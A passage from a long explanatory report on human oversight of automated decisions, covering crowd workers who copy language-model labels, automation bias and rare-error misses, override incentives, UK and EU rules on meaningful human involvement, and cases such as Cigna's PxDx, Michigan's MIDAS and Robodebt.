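| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | The whole set | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 that o3 often failed | 59.4% |

The table doesn't rank the tests by quality, because an answer that experts disagree with, a contradiction in the literature and an unfair software test are different kinds of problem, and some matter more than others.

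### Labellers who use language models

A labeller paid 30 cents a comparison can also paste the two answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. This takes a few seconds, and the result may look more careful than a hurried human decision.

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because it came from a summarising task and both the models and people's habits have changed. In later research, 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using models to answer open-ended questions. Both figures appear in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 155 researchers conducted between August 2025 and March 2026.

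Of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers that a model seemed to have written. Among those with over five years' experience, 60% had. These are shares of researchers, so they don't measure how many workers used models or how many answers were affected. Some of the other 56 may have designed their tasks well, and others may not have looked for model-written answers.

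The 44 researchers mostly relied on clues to tell whether workers had used AI. Twenty-eight had noticed a typical AI writing style, and 28 had noticed unusually fast work. Nine had workers who said they had used an AI tool. Of the 41 researchers who had expected workers to use AI, 31 took precautions, most often a warning or an attention check. About a third of them disabled copying and pasting. A determined worker can get around all of these measures, and Velutharambath and colleagues caution that a warning may even give workers the idea of using AI.

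Mistaken suspicion also harms workers. Seventeen of the 44 researchers rejected suspect work and seven withheld payment, although nobody can reliably tell a model's text from a person's. A worker who writes quickly and well may lose a day's earnings because the text is mistaken for a model's. Nine of the 155 researchers used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, so the temptation isn't confined to poorly paid workers.

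### Why copied labels look like good ones

A majority vote corrects careless mistakes only when workers make them independently. If three workers all copy the same model's answers, and the model is wrong on 10% of cases, the majority is wrong on 10% too. The copied labels also agree perfectly, so the usual measures of reviewer agreement would be higher for them than for labels produced independently.

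When workers use models to produce labels, the harm depends on what the labels are for. A company that wants to know whether photographs contain a bicycle may not care whether a person or a model checked them, but a researcher studying how people feel about a joke can't learn that from a model's answers. Many of the researchers surveyed worried that answers written with models are more alike and reflect fewer points of view. If developers train a chatbot on labels copied from another chatbot, it learns that chatbot's preferences instead of people's.

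When an answer is a single click, writing style can't reveal copying. Zhang and colleagues propose a way to detect it without knowing the right answers. The organisation asks a language model to label the same items and groups them by the model's answer. Within each group, it measures how often two workers agree on the same item, then subtracts how often one worker's answer to an item matches the other's answer to a different item.

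Suppose the model labelled a group of posts toxic, and 70% of them really are. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that careful workers are always right.

| Pair of workers | Agreement on the same post | Agreement across different posts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 100% | 58% | 42 |
| One careful, one copying the model | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Both copying the model | 100% | 100% | 0 |
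| Both guessing at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

One way to score workers who check a model's labels is to measure how often two of them agree about the same post, then subtract how often they agree about unrelated posts. Two workers who always accept the model's label score zero, because they agree every time in both cases. Careful workers score above zero because both notice which posts the model got wrong.

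In tests with two sets of subjective labels and five kinds of language model, this method was more robust than the alternatives at finding simulated cheats in mixed groups of workers. It is designed to catch workers who copy or guess on some items and work honestly on the rest. A worker who thinks about each item and then blends in the model's answer is much harder to detect. If workers use a different model from the one the organisation chose, some of the errors they have in common will look like real insight.

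The method also works only if people know something the model doesn't. If the model were right about every post, careful workers would have nothing to add and score zero too. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the method to tasks where human judgment is still the standard, such as personal preferences.

### When the model is the better labeller

For many simple tasks, human labels may no longer be the standard. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 claim by Gilardi and colleagues that ChatGPT might already be better than crowd workers on platforms such as Mechanical Turk. Zhang and colleagues cite research from the same year in which GPT labelled emotion and sentiment more consistently and reliably than human labellers did. Models have improved a great deal since then, and in some comparisons they also cost less than crowd workers. If a third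 of the workers are using a model anyway, an organisation might do better to run one itself, since it would at least know which model and instructions produced the labels.

The survey of researchers gives a small example of combining human and model analysis. Two of its authors read 127 written answers and identified 26 themes, and an open model, Qwen 3.5, separately did the same. Most of the model's themes matched theirs, and two were new and useful enough to add. But the model also produced many near-duplicates, which the authors had to sort out.

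Judging the quality of a text is harder than sorting it into categories. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted language models as judges before establishing what the models' scores mean. They cite evidence that models often apply a different definition of a criterion from the written one, and mix up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance.

Critics also question the human scores that researchers use to validate models that rate text. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, labellers compared five summaries at a time and rated each from 1 to 5. Later researchers asked models to rate fluency from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or to choose between two summaries, and some changed or dropped the definition of fluency. If a model's scores then match the human ones, it is unclear what the two have in common. Agreement can even look better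 than it should when the human labellers were unsure.

This is an argument about poor testing, and much of its evidence comes from older models. It doesn't show that a current model with clear instructions would judge worse than a crowd worker who has 90 seconds. A model's reliability also depends on how much judgment the task requires. To grade Humanity's Last Exam, a model only has to decide whether an answer matches the official one, which is fairly easy. But even a model that does this perfectly will mark a correct answer wrong whenever the official answer is wrong.

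### What expert checking costs

Reviewing all 13,000 questions submitted to Humanity's Last Exam once, at five minutes each, takes about 1,080 hours. If a proper check took two hours per question, the total would be 26,000 hours, or about 13 people working full time for a year. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $2.6 million, more than five times the prize money. Each check would cost $200, compared with 30 cents for an opinion about two chatbot answers.

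Adding a second expert doubles the cost of review, but the audits suggest that one expert is often not enough. Phan and colleagues describe cases in which only one reviewer knew of something essential to confirming the answer, such as a decades-old paper. Screening SWE-bench in 2024 took about 5,100 individual reviews to produce 500 problems, and the 2026 audit added at least 828 more reviews. OpenAI says that finding the flaws took several large labelling campaigns.

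Checking only the 2,500 published questions would be cheaper. At two hours each, it would take 5,000 hours and cost $500,000 at the same rate, as much as the organisers offered in prizes for writing the questions.

Software can further reduce the experts' work by finding the doubtful questions first, as it did for FrontierMath. It flagged about a third of the 350 problems, or roughly 117, so experts who read only those would have had a third of the work. But Epoch eventually corrected or removed 147. The first count covered only fatal errors, so some of the other 30 may have been minor, but the experts could have missed all 30.

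## Why do reviewers approve what the machine proposes?

In the FrontierMath audit, software pointed experts to problems that might be wrong. Many reviewers have a harder task because a machine proposes an answer and they must find out for themselves whether it is wrong. To correct an error, a reviewer must examine the case, notice the mistake and override the proposal.

Suppose a program proposes decisions in 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer opens every case but examines only 30% of them closely, so on average she takes a close look at six of the errors. She notices 70% of those, and overrides the program in 90% of the cases where she notices a mistake:

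20 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 3.78

She corrects fewer than four errors and approves the other 16, although she acts on nearly every mistake she notices. Acting on all of them would only raise the total to 4.2. Examining every case closely would raise it to 12.6, but that takes time, and if her hours stay the same, she will probably notice less in each case. The example also assumes that errors are as common in the cases she skims as in the ones she examines. A reviewer who can tell which cases are doubtful will do better.

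Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A reviewer can show it by barely looking at a case, or by looking but letting the machine's answer sway her.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are bad at monitoring reliable machines. In the industrial plants she wrote about, designers automated what they could and left operators to watch the process and take over when something went wrong. Research had already shown that people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Operators who rarely run a plant by hand also lose the skills they need in an emergency. And if a company automates a decision because a computer makes it better than a person, the operator can't easily check it beyond judging whether the result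 seems acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

A claims handler has a steady supply of cases to decide, so the half-hour limit doesn't apply to her directly. But she may still lose skill, since two years of approving ready-made decisions would give her little practice in making her own.

Reliable machines also weaken the incentive to check. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua presents a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves, so a very good algorithm may lead to worse joint results than a mediocre one. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI can make it more expensive to motivate the people overseeing it. In the example above, a reviewer who spends five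 minutes on each case comes across an error about every four hours. If the program made a tenth as many errors, she would come across one every 42 hours. An employer who paid her a bonus for each error she found would have to make the bonus ten times as large to keep her hourly reward the same.

Even a reviewer who spends time on a case may not examine the part that matters. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies of radiologists, who miss as many as 30% of cancers. In more than a third of these misses, the radiologist never looked directly at the area around the cancer.

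Some people prefer not to know the reasons behind an AI's predictions. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers. They willingly used an AI's predictions, but when their financial incentives conflicted with fairness, they avoided explanations that would have made them confront the conflict.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

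A good machine makes few errors, and people often overlook things they seldom find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. Another is that they get used to answering "no" and press the key too quickly. In a similar task run by other researchers, people who were allowed to correct their last answer caught their own mistakes, which suggests that haste explains some of the misses.

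Experienced professionals have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases contained cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the miss rate was 30% in normal work and 12% in the later session. The same cancers appeared in both settings, so their difficulty can't explain the gap, although radiologists may also behave differently in a test.

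The frequency of each kind of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly catches a program's common mistakes may therefore still miss a rare one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that airport screeners are also prone to missing rare targets, and that most attempts to reduce this effect have had little success.

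These experiments tested image search, which is a different task from checking a benefit decision or a paragraph of text. At Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates, a person who searches 1,000 images misses 3 of 10 targets when targets are rare and 35 of 500 when they are common. If the targets were a machine's errors, the reviewer would catch a smaller share of the better machine's errors but leave far fewer uncorrected, so the results don't imply that a worse machine would be safer.

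### The MIT Solve experiment

An experiment with 228 evaluators tested how much a machine's recommendation changes people's decisions. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a study led from Harvard Business School and the University of Washington, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. They randomly chose 48 of the 531 entries to its 2024 health competition. The evaluators had to pass or reject each entry they saw, with a countdown of two and a half minutes.

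Seventy-two of the evaluators were staff, judges or other affiliates of MIT Solve, whom the researchers counted as experts. The other 156 were students. Each person worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with that recommendation plus a written rationale. GPT-4 could recommend rejection on objective grounds, such as the lack of a prototype, or on subjective ones, such as poor overall quality.

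The table shows how often people's decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation. People in the first condition couldn't see it, so their figures show how often they would have agreed anyway.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Without AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on objective grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |
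| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The rationale made a clear difference only for subjective rejections, which people found least convincing without it. Experts and students reacted similarly, except that the rationale made students more willing to accept a recommendation to pass an entry. The AI didn't make people faster, so they weren't simply using it to finish early.

The researchers also recorded mouse clicks for most of the evaluators. When GPT-4 gave a rationale for rejecting an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to pass the entry anyway. They may have found mistakes in the rationale by looking more closely, or they may have already disagreed and clicked around for evidence to support their view.

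Following a recommendation isn't necessarily a mistake. Lane and colleagues compared the decisions with ratings from outside judges and found that people who saw only the recommendation chose better entries than people without AI. Adding the rationale removed that advantage. A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), instead finds that both AI groups did better than people working alone, but still finds no benefit from the rationale. It warns that a rationale may lead people to reject promising but unconventional ideas. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* emphasises this danger and calls all 228 evaluators experienced, which seems inconsistent with the number of students among them.

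The evidence for automation bias is stronger when researchers know the advice is wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system, and incorrect advice affected their judgments. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Ortmann Lee, 2026) describes an experiment on Duolingo's English test in which human review amplified the AI's false signals.

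### Changing the wrong answers

People can also intervene often and make things worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Participants received estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers chose nearly identical pairs of estimates and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average.

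Participants who had to submit the estimate unchanged were off by 17.4 percentiles on average, compared with 18.0 for those who could change it. The difference was small, but the changes made predictions less accurate overall, even though the participants making them had a financial reason to be accurate.

They changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not rubber-stamping. But they were less likely to change the estimates with the largest errors, those off by at least 26 percentiles, than the others (60% compared with 64%). When they did change an estimate, they also moved the worst ones less, by an average of 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the others.

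Reviewers struggle to notice an error, however carefully they examine a case, if they have no information that the machine lacks. Inattention is therefore probably not the main reason they approve what it proposes. The participants saw the same nine facts about each pupil as the model did, including family background and favourite subject, so they could not see when a pupil had done far better than those facts suggested.

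Participants also showed some sign of automation bias. They were as likely to change the model's estimates as a person's, but their changes to the model's were slightly smaller.

### Experts who were not swayed

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. Admissions officers had each applicant's essays and recommendation letters, and saw a score from 1 to 10 beside the application, based on the predicted chance of admission.

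The researchers built two models with the same method and slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the officer saw one model's score, chosen at random. On average, showing the officer the higher score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially, which suggests that officers did not follow the scores closely.

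This is strong evidence that experts don't always follow a machine, because it comes from real decisions and a large randomised experiment. But every officer saw a score, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have decided without one. Lee and colleagues think that officers treated the score as one piece of information among many, though the result would be much the same if they had ignored it. The study also doesn't establish whether the admissions decisions were good.

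The officers also weren't approving a proposal. The score didn't admit or reject anyone, so an officer who disagreed with it had nothing to override. The MIT Solve evaluators saw an explicit recommendation to pass or reject and had two and a half minutes to decide whether it was right.

Experts can sometimes tell when a machine is wrong. In a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, child-welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was incorrect, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Sele and Chugunova found the opposite. One likely reason for the difference is that hotline workers learn things from callers that the score leaves out.

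### Judges and risk scores

American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another offence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that judges often override the scores, and that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on sentencing and pretrial decisions.

A judge who departs from a risk score is departing from a prediction that is far from perfect. When one review compared defendants who went on to reoffend or miss a hearing with those who didn't, the pretrial tools ranked the right person in a pair as riskier about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The judge may also know something relevant that the tool doesn't use. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges can react to irrelevant details, such as a defendant's demeanour.

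*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions, found that 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 90% did worse. The successful judges seemed to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

Judges also have aims other than prediction. Stevenson and Doleac, as summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that higher risk scores in Virginia led to longer sentences, but that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. The judges used the scores less over time, and the expected gains in public safety never came. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence unjust, so an override doesn't always mean that the judge disagrees with the prediction.

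Discretion can also introduce unfairness. Albright found that judges in Kentucky overrode a recommended default to impose harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

### What an override rate reveals

The override rate is easy to collect, but it counts good and bad overrides together. The table shows four invented reviewers who each see the same 1,000 yes-or-no proposals, of which 20 are wrong. Overriding a correct proposal creates an error.

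| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Attentive to a few cases | 0.4% | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Always overrides the wrong cases | 2% | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Suspicious of everything | 15% | 15 | 135 | 140 |

Two reviewers each override 2% of proposals, but one removes every error and the other doubles the number of errors. The suspicious reviewer has by far the highest override rate and corrects three-quarters of the program's errors, but she leaves seven times as many errors as the program made. The reviewer who overrides only four proposals improves the results, although a manager might suspect her of rubber-stamping.

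High override rates can also reflect too little trust in a good machine. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the chance that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI would have alone, partly because they sometimes overrode it even when its estimate was 95%.

It is more useful to check the cases independently and compare how often a reviewer overrides wrong proposals with how often she overrides correct ones. She adds information only if she overrides wrong proposals at a higher rate. Even then, she can do harm if correct proposals greatly outnumber wrong ones. The suspicious reviewer does harm this way, although she overrides 75% of the wrong proposals and only 14% of the correct ones.

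### Quotas, paperwork and blame

The participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had no boss to please, and they still made smaller changes to estimates from a model. At work, a reviewer may also approve a proposal she believes is wrong because her organisation makes overriding it hard.

Suppose a reviewer must finish 150 cases in six productive hours. Approving a proposal takes two minutes, while overriding one takes 12, because she has to write a justification and get a supervisor's signature. If she approved everything, she would finish in five hours. Each override adds 10 minutes, so the remaining hour is enough for six, or 4% of her cases. If the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, she can't correct all 15 errors and meet her quota, even if she notices every one.

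Requiring reviewers to justify overrides can still be sensible, since it discourages careless ones and leaves a record that others can check. It doesn't always stop reviewers from overriding, as the child-welfare workers showed. But it makes approval the easier choice if reviewers don't have to justify approvals too.

Blame can have a similar effect. Imagine that a reviewer gets ten times as much blame for a mistaken override as for approving a machine's mistake, because in the second case her manager blames the software. If she is 80% sure that a proposal is wrong, overriding it carries a 20% chance of the heavy blame, and approving it an 80% chance of blame a tenth as severe:

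- expected blame for overriding: 0.20 × 10 = 2
- expected blame for approving: 0.80 × 1 = 0.8

The reviewer can be better off approving a decision she thinks is probably wrong. With these numbers, overriding it is in her own interest only if she is at least about 91% sure it is wrong. If both mistakes carried equal blame, she would only need to be more than 50% sure.

Fear of blame doesn't always lead reviewers to follow the machine's recommendation. A judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score may face public anger if that person commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a detained defendant would have done no harm. A judge who worries about blame therefore has a reason to follow a high score and override a low one.

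These pressures and automation bias can produce the same record of approvals, so an organisation has to test for them separately. It could ask reviewers to rejudge a sample of errors they had approved, mixed with correct decisions, without paperwork or consequences. If they recognised the errors within the usual time, the paperwork or consequences of overriding would be a likely explanation for the approvals. If they needed more time, the quota would be the more likely cause. If they still approved the errors, they might lack the necessary information or skill, or trust the machine too much.

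## When is a human sign-off only a formality?

An organisation can run such tests on its own reviewers, but someone who has lost a job or a benefit usually can't and depends on the law instead. In many countries, the law grants people extra rights when software alone made the decision. An organisation can try to avoid honouring those rights by pointing to an employee who approved the result, so regulators and courts need a way to tell whether the employee really took part in the decision.

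### The UK's test

The UK has written such a test into its data protection law. Article 22A, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* introduced, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article covers decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as refusing a benefit, a job or a loan. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) dates the change to 5 February 2026. A more permissive system built on safeguards replaced a general ban with narrow exceptions.

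The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained the test in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ADM stands for automated decision-making. According to the draft, a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can still affect the result;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
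- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria in every case. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, because designers finish their work long before any individual case arises. The ICO does consider human involvement meaningful in one of the draft's examples, where a clocking-in system shows that an employee has repeatedly been late and an HR manager looks at the data before deciding whether to issue a warning.

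The ICO closed its consultation on the draft in May 2026, so details may change. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) described a statutory code on AI and automated decisions as still forthcoming.

A decision that fails the test is usually still legal, but the company must apply safeguards. It must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and give them access to a person who can intervene. An employer may therefore either automate decisions openly with these safeguards or have a person properly consider each case. An applicant whose rejection gets only a token review receives neither the safeguards nor proper consideration.

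### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO also studied how 30 employers used software that scores job applicants, between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most believed their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who went through. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

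Low-scoring applicants were mostly the ones who missed out on meaningful review. Managers with many applications concentrated on the high scorers and were unlikely to look at the others' scores or answers. The ICO describes a manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. She has been trained to review them all, but she studies the green ones, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button to reject them.

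The same manager can therefore provide meaningful review for one applicant and token review for the next, and her average time per applicant won't show the difference. Suppose she has 500 applicants and spends six minutes on each of the 50 green ones and four seconds on each of the other 450. That takes five and a half hours, or about 40 seconds per applicant, which might look acceptable for a first sift. But nobody has considered nine-tenths of the applications. Giving those 450 people five minutes each would take another 37.5 hours, and the employer bought the software to avoid that work.

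Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is across the economy. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company. In it, 37% reported automating rejections entirely, so they were aware that no person made the decision.

### European rules on nominal involvement

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), published by the Dutch data protection authority, quotes European regulators' guidance that a company can't avoid this rule by "fabricating human involvement".

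The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that she would repay it. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without legal protection, because the lender might not know how SCHUFA reached the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, could deny having decided anything.

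SCHUFA shows that the last person to handle a case isn't necessarily the one who decides it. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment And Publishes Guidance* reports that Spain's regulator applied similar reasoning to a company that planned to rank job applicants with AI. The company promised that a person would always make the final decision. The regulator warned that this person must be able to assess the score critically and reach a conclusion that the score hasn't predetermined.

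In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under these rules, mainly because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low ratings, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026). Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports the authority's view that human intervention must be able to change the outcome. Uber has appealed. It told the press that it abandoned these policies years ago and now has people review such decisions, according to Key4biz's *Uber multata per quasi un miliardo di dollari in Olanda*.

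Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under an amendment that the National Law Review reported in July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

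Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which already applies, requires qualified staff to supervise the handling of complaints and bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. The original removal can still be fully automatic. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), doubt that review this late can prevent the harm from a wrongful removal.

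### Four questions

These tests use different words and apply to different decisions, but four questions cover most of what they require of a reviewer. Did she have enough time? Did she have the information she needed? Did she have the authority to change the result? Could she disagree without being punished?

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens declines to name a minimum review time, because a decision with minor consequences may need much less time than one that leads to someone losing their home. But an organisation can work out how long its reviewers would need to read the relevant material and compare that with how long they spend.

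A reviewer needs the training to interpret a file as well as access to it. Ideally, she also has information that the software lacks. In one of the Dutch examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a supervisor quickly sees that he had a dentist's appointment. If she could see only the score and the clocking-in times, she would have little basis for disagreeing.

Formal authority may be useless if the reviewer can't use it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens imagines a manager who gets an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately notices that the software has picked the wrong person. Nobody has told the manager how to correct the system, so the error stands.

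Poland's job centres show why the fourth question is separate from the third. From 2014 to 2019, they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change a person's group but rarely used it. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check and that staff would "have to explain themselves". The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, and that advisers had heavy workloads and little training.

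Employees may put their organisation first even without an explicit threat. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals by the European Commission's research centre. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. The EDPS therefore includes a reviewer's intentions among the conditions for effective oversight. Intentions are hard to inspect, but an outsider can ask to see performance targets and disciplinary records.

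The table lists evidence that could help answer each question.

| Question | Useful evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Logged time per case, separately for approvals and rejections | A file can stay open while the reviewer does something else |
| Information | The screen and documents the reviewer could see | Access doesn't show that she read them |
| Authority | Written powers, and overrides that took effect | A supervisor may have to approve every override |
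| Freedom from penalty | Targets, appraisals and what happened to people who disagreed | Informal pressure leaves few records |

If the answer to the question about authority is no, the sign-off is only a formality, because the reviewer can't change anything. Lack of time and fear of punishment vary in degree and may affect some cases more than others. Even when the answer to all four questions is yes, the reviewer may still make bad decisions by trusting the machine too much.

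### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system at the American health insurer Cigna. The software checked the test or treatment on a bill and the patient's diagnosis against a list of combinations that Cigna would pay for. If the pair wasn't on the list, the software prepared a denial for a Cigna doctor to sign.

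According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that doctors signed 50 denials in about 10 seconds without opening the patients' files.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent two minutes on each of just 1% of the cases, they would have used up all 100 hours. Spending five minutes on every case would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 100 doctors working six productive hours a day for two months.

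The doctors clearly did not have time to consider each patient's circumstances, and according to ProPublica they did not look at the information either. They did have authority, because only their signature made the denial official. It is less clear whether they could safely have refused to sign. In a 2024 ProPublica article, Debby Day, a former medical director at Cigna, said that managers measured doctors' speed and threatened to fire her for working too slowly. She was describing Cigna's medical reviews generally, so her account is only indirect evidence about PxDx.

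Cigna called the 2023 report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, that it speeds up payment for common, relatively inexpensive tests, and that it pays most of the claims it checks. The check takes place after treatment, so, as the company pointed out, nobody is refused care because of it, but a patient can still be left with the bill.

Cigna's description of the software may well be accurate. If a plan never covers a particular test for a particular diagnosis, software can apply that rule without help, and a doctor who studies the file for five minutes will usually agree. But a denial based only on a list is an automated decision, and the signature falsely suggests to the patient that a doctor has judged whether the test was necessary.

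Patients who sued Cigna in California in 2023 argue that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that software made it instead. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

### Some human involvement in Michigan

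Michigan's fraud-detection system, MIDAS, offers a rare comparison between decisions with and without a person. In the audit described earlier, 93% of its purely automatic fraud findings were wrong. The state later reviewed a larger group, whose results Robert Charette reported in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018:

| How Michigan made the fraud finding | Findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
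|---|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

In the larger review, the error rate for automatic findings was somewhat lower, but the gap between the two groups was still very wide. These figures don't necessarily show that people roughly halved the rate of false accusations.

There are two problems with that conclusion. First, the groups probably differed from the start. MIDAS sent suspects an online questionnaire and could find them guilty of fraud if they did not answer within ten days. Many had stopped using their online accounts because they no longer claimed benefits. People who never saw the questions could not clear themselves, so the automatic group may have contained more innocent people for that reason alone.

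The other obstacle is that the table counts only accusations that Michigan went ahead with, not those that staff rejected. Suppose the software's original suspicions in the second group were also wrong 85% of the time, and staff never cleared anyone who was guilty. Staff would then have needed to reject about 61,700 suspicions to bring the error rate among the remaining 22,589 down to 44%. That would be impressive work, but such a large number is also a reason to suspect that the software had sent them stronger cases to begin with.

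Michigan's figures support the narrower conclusion that some human involvement did not prevent thousands of false accusations. "Some human involvement" could mean that an official investigated the claim for an hour or clicked once, so the phrase can't be used to answer any of the four questions. In 2022, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

### Robodebt removed the check

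Australia's Robodebt scheme had a different main fault from these cases, though it often appears alongside them. The scheme compared the income that benefit recipients reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, and demanded repayment when the two seemed inconsistent. Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, for instance by asking employers for payroll records. Robodebt left recipients to disprove them. If they couldn't, or didn't respond, the system divided their annual income evenly across the year.

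A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lose her job and truthfully report no income for the other 13 while she receives benefits. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no job, so the system treats A$13,000 as unreported income and claims back some of her benefits.

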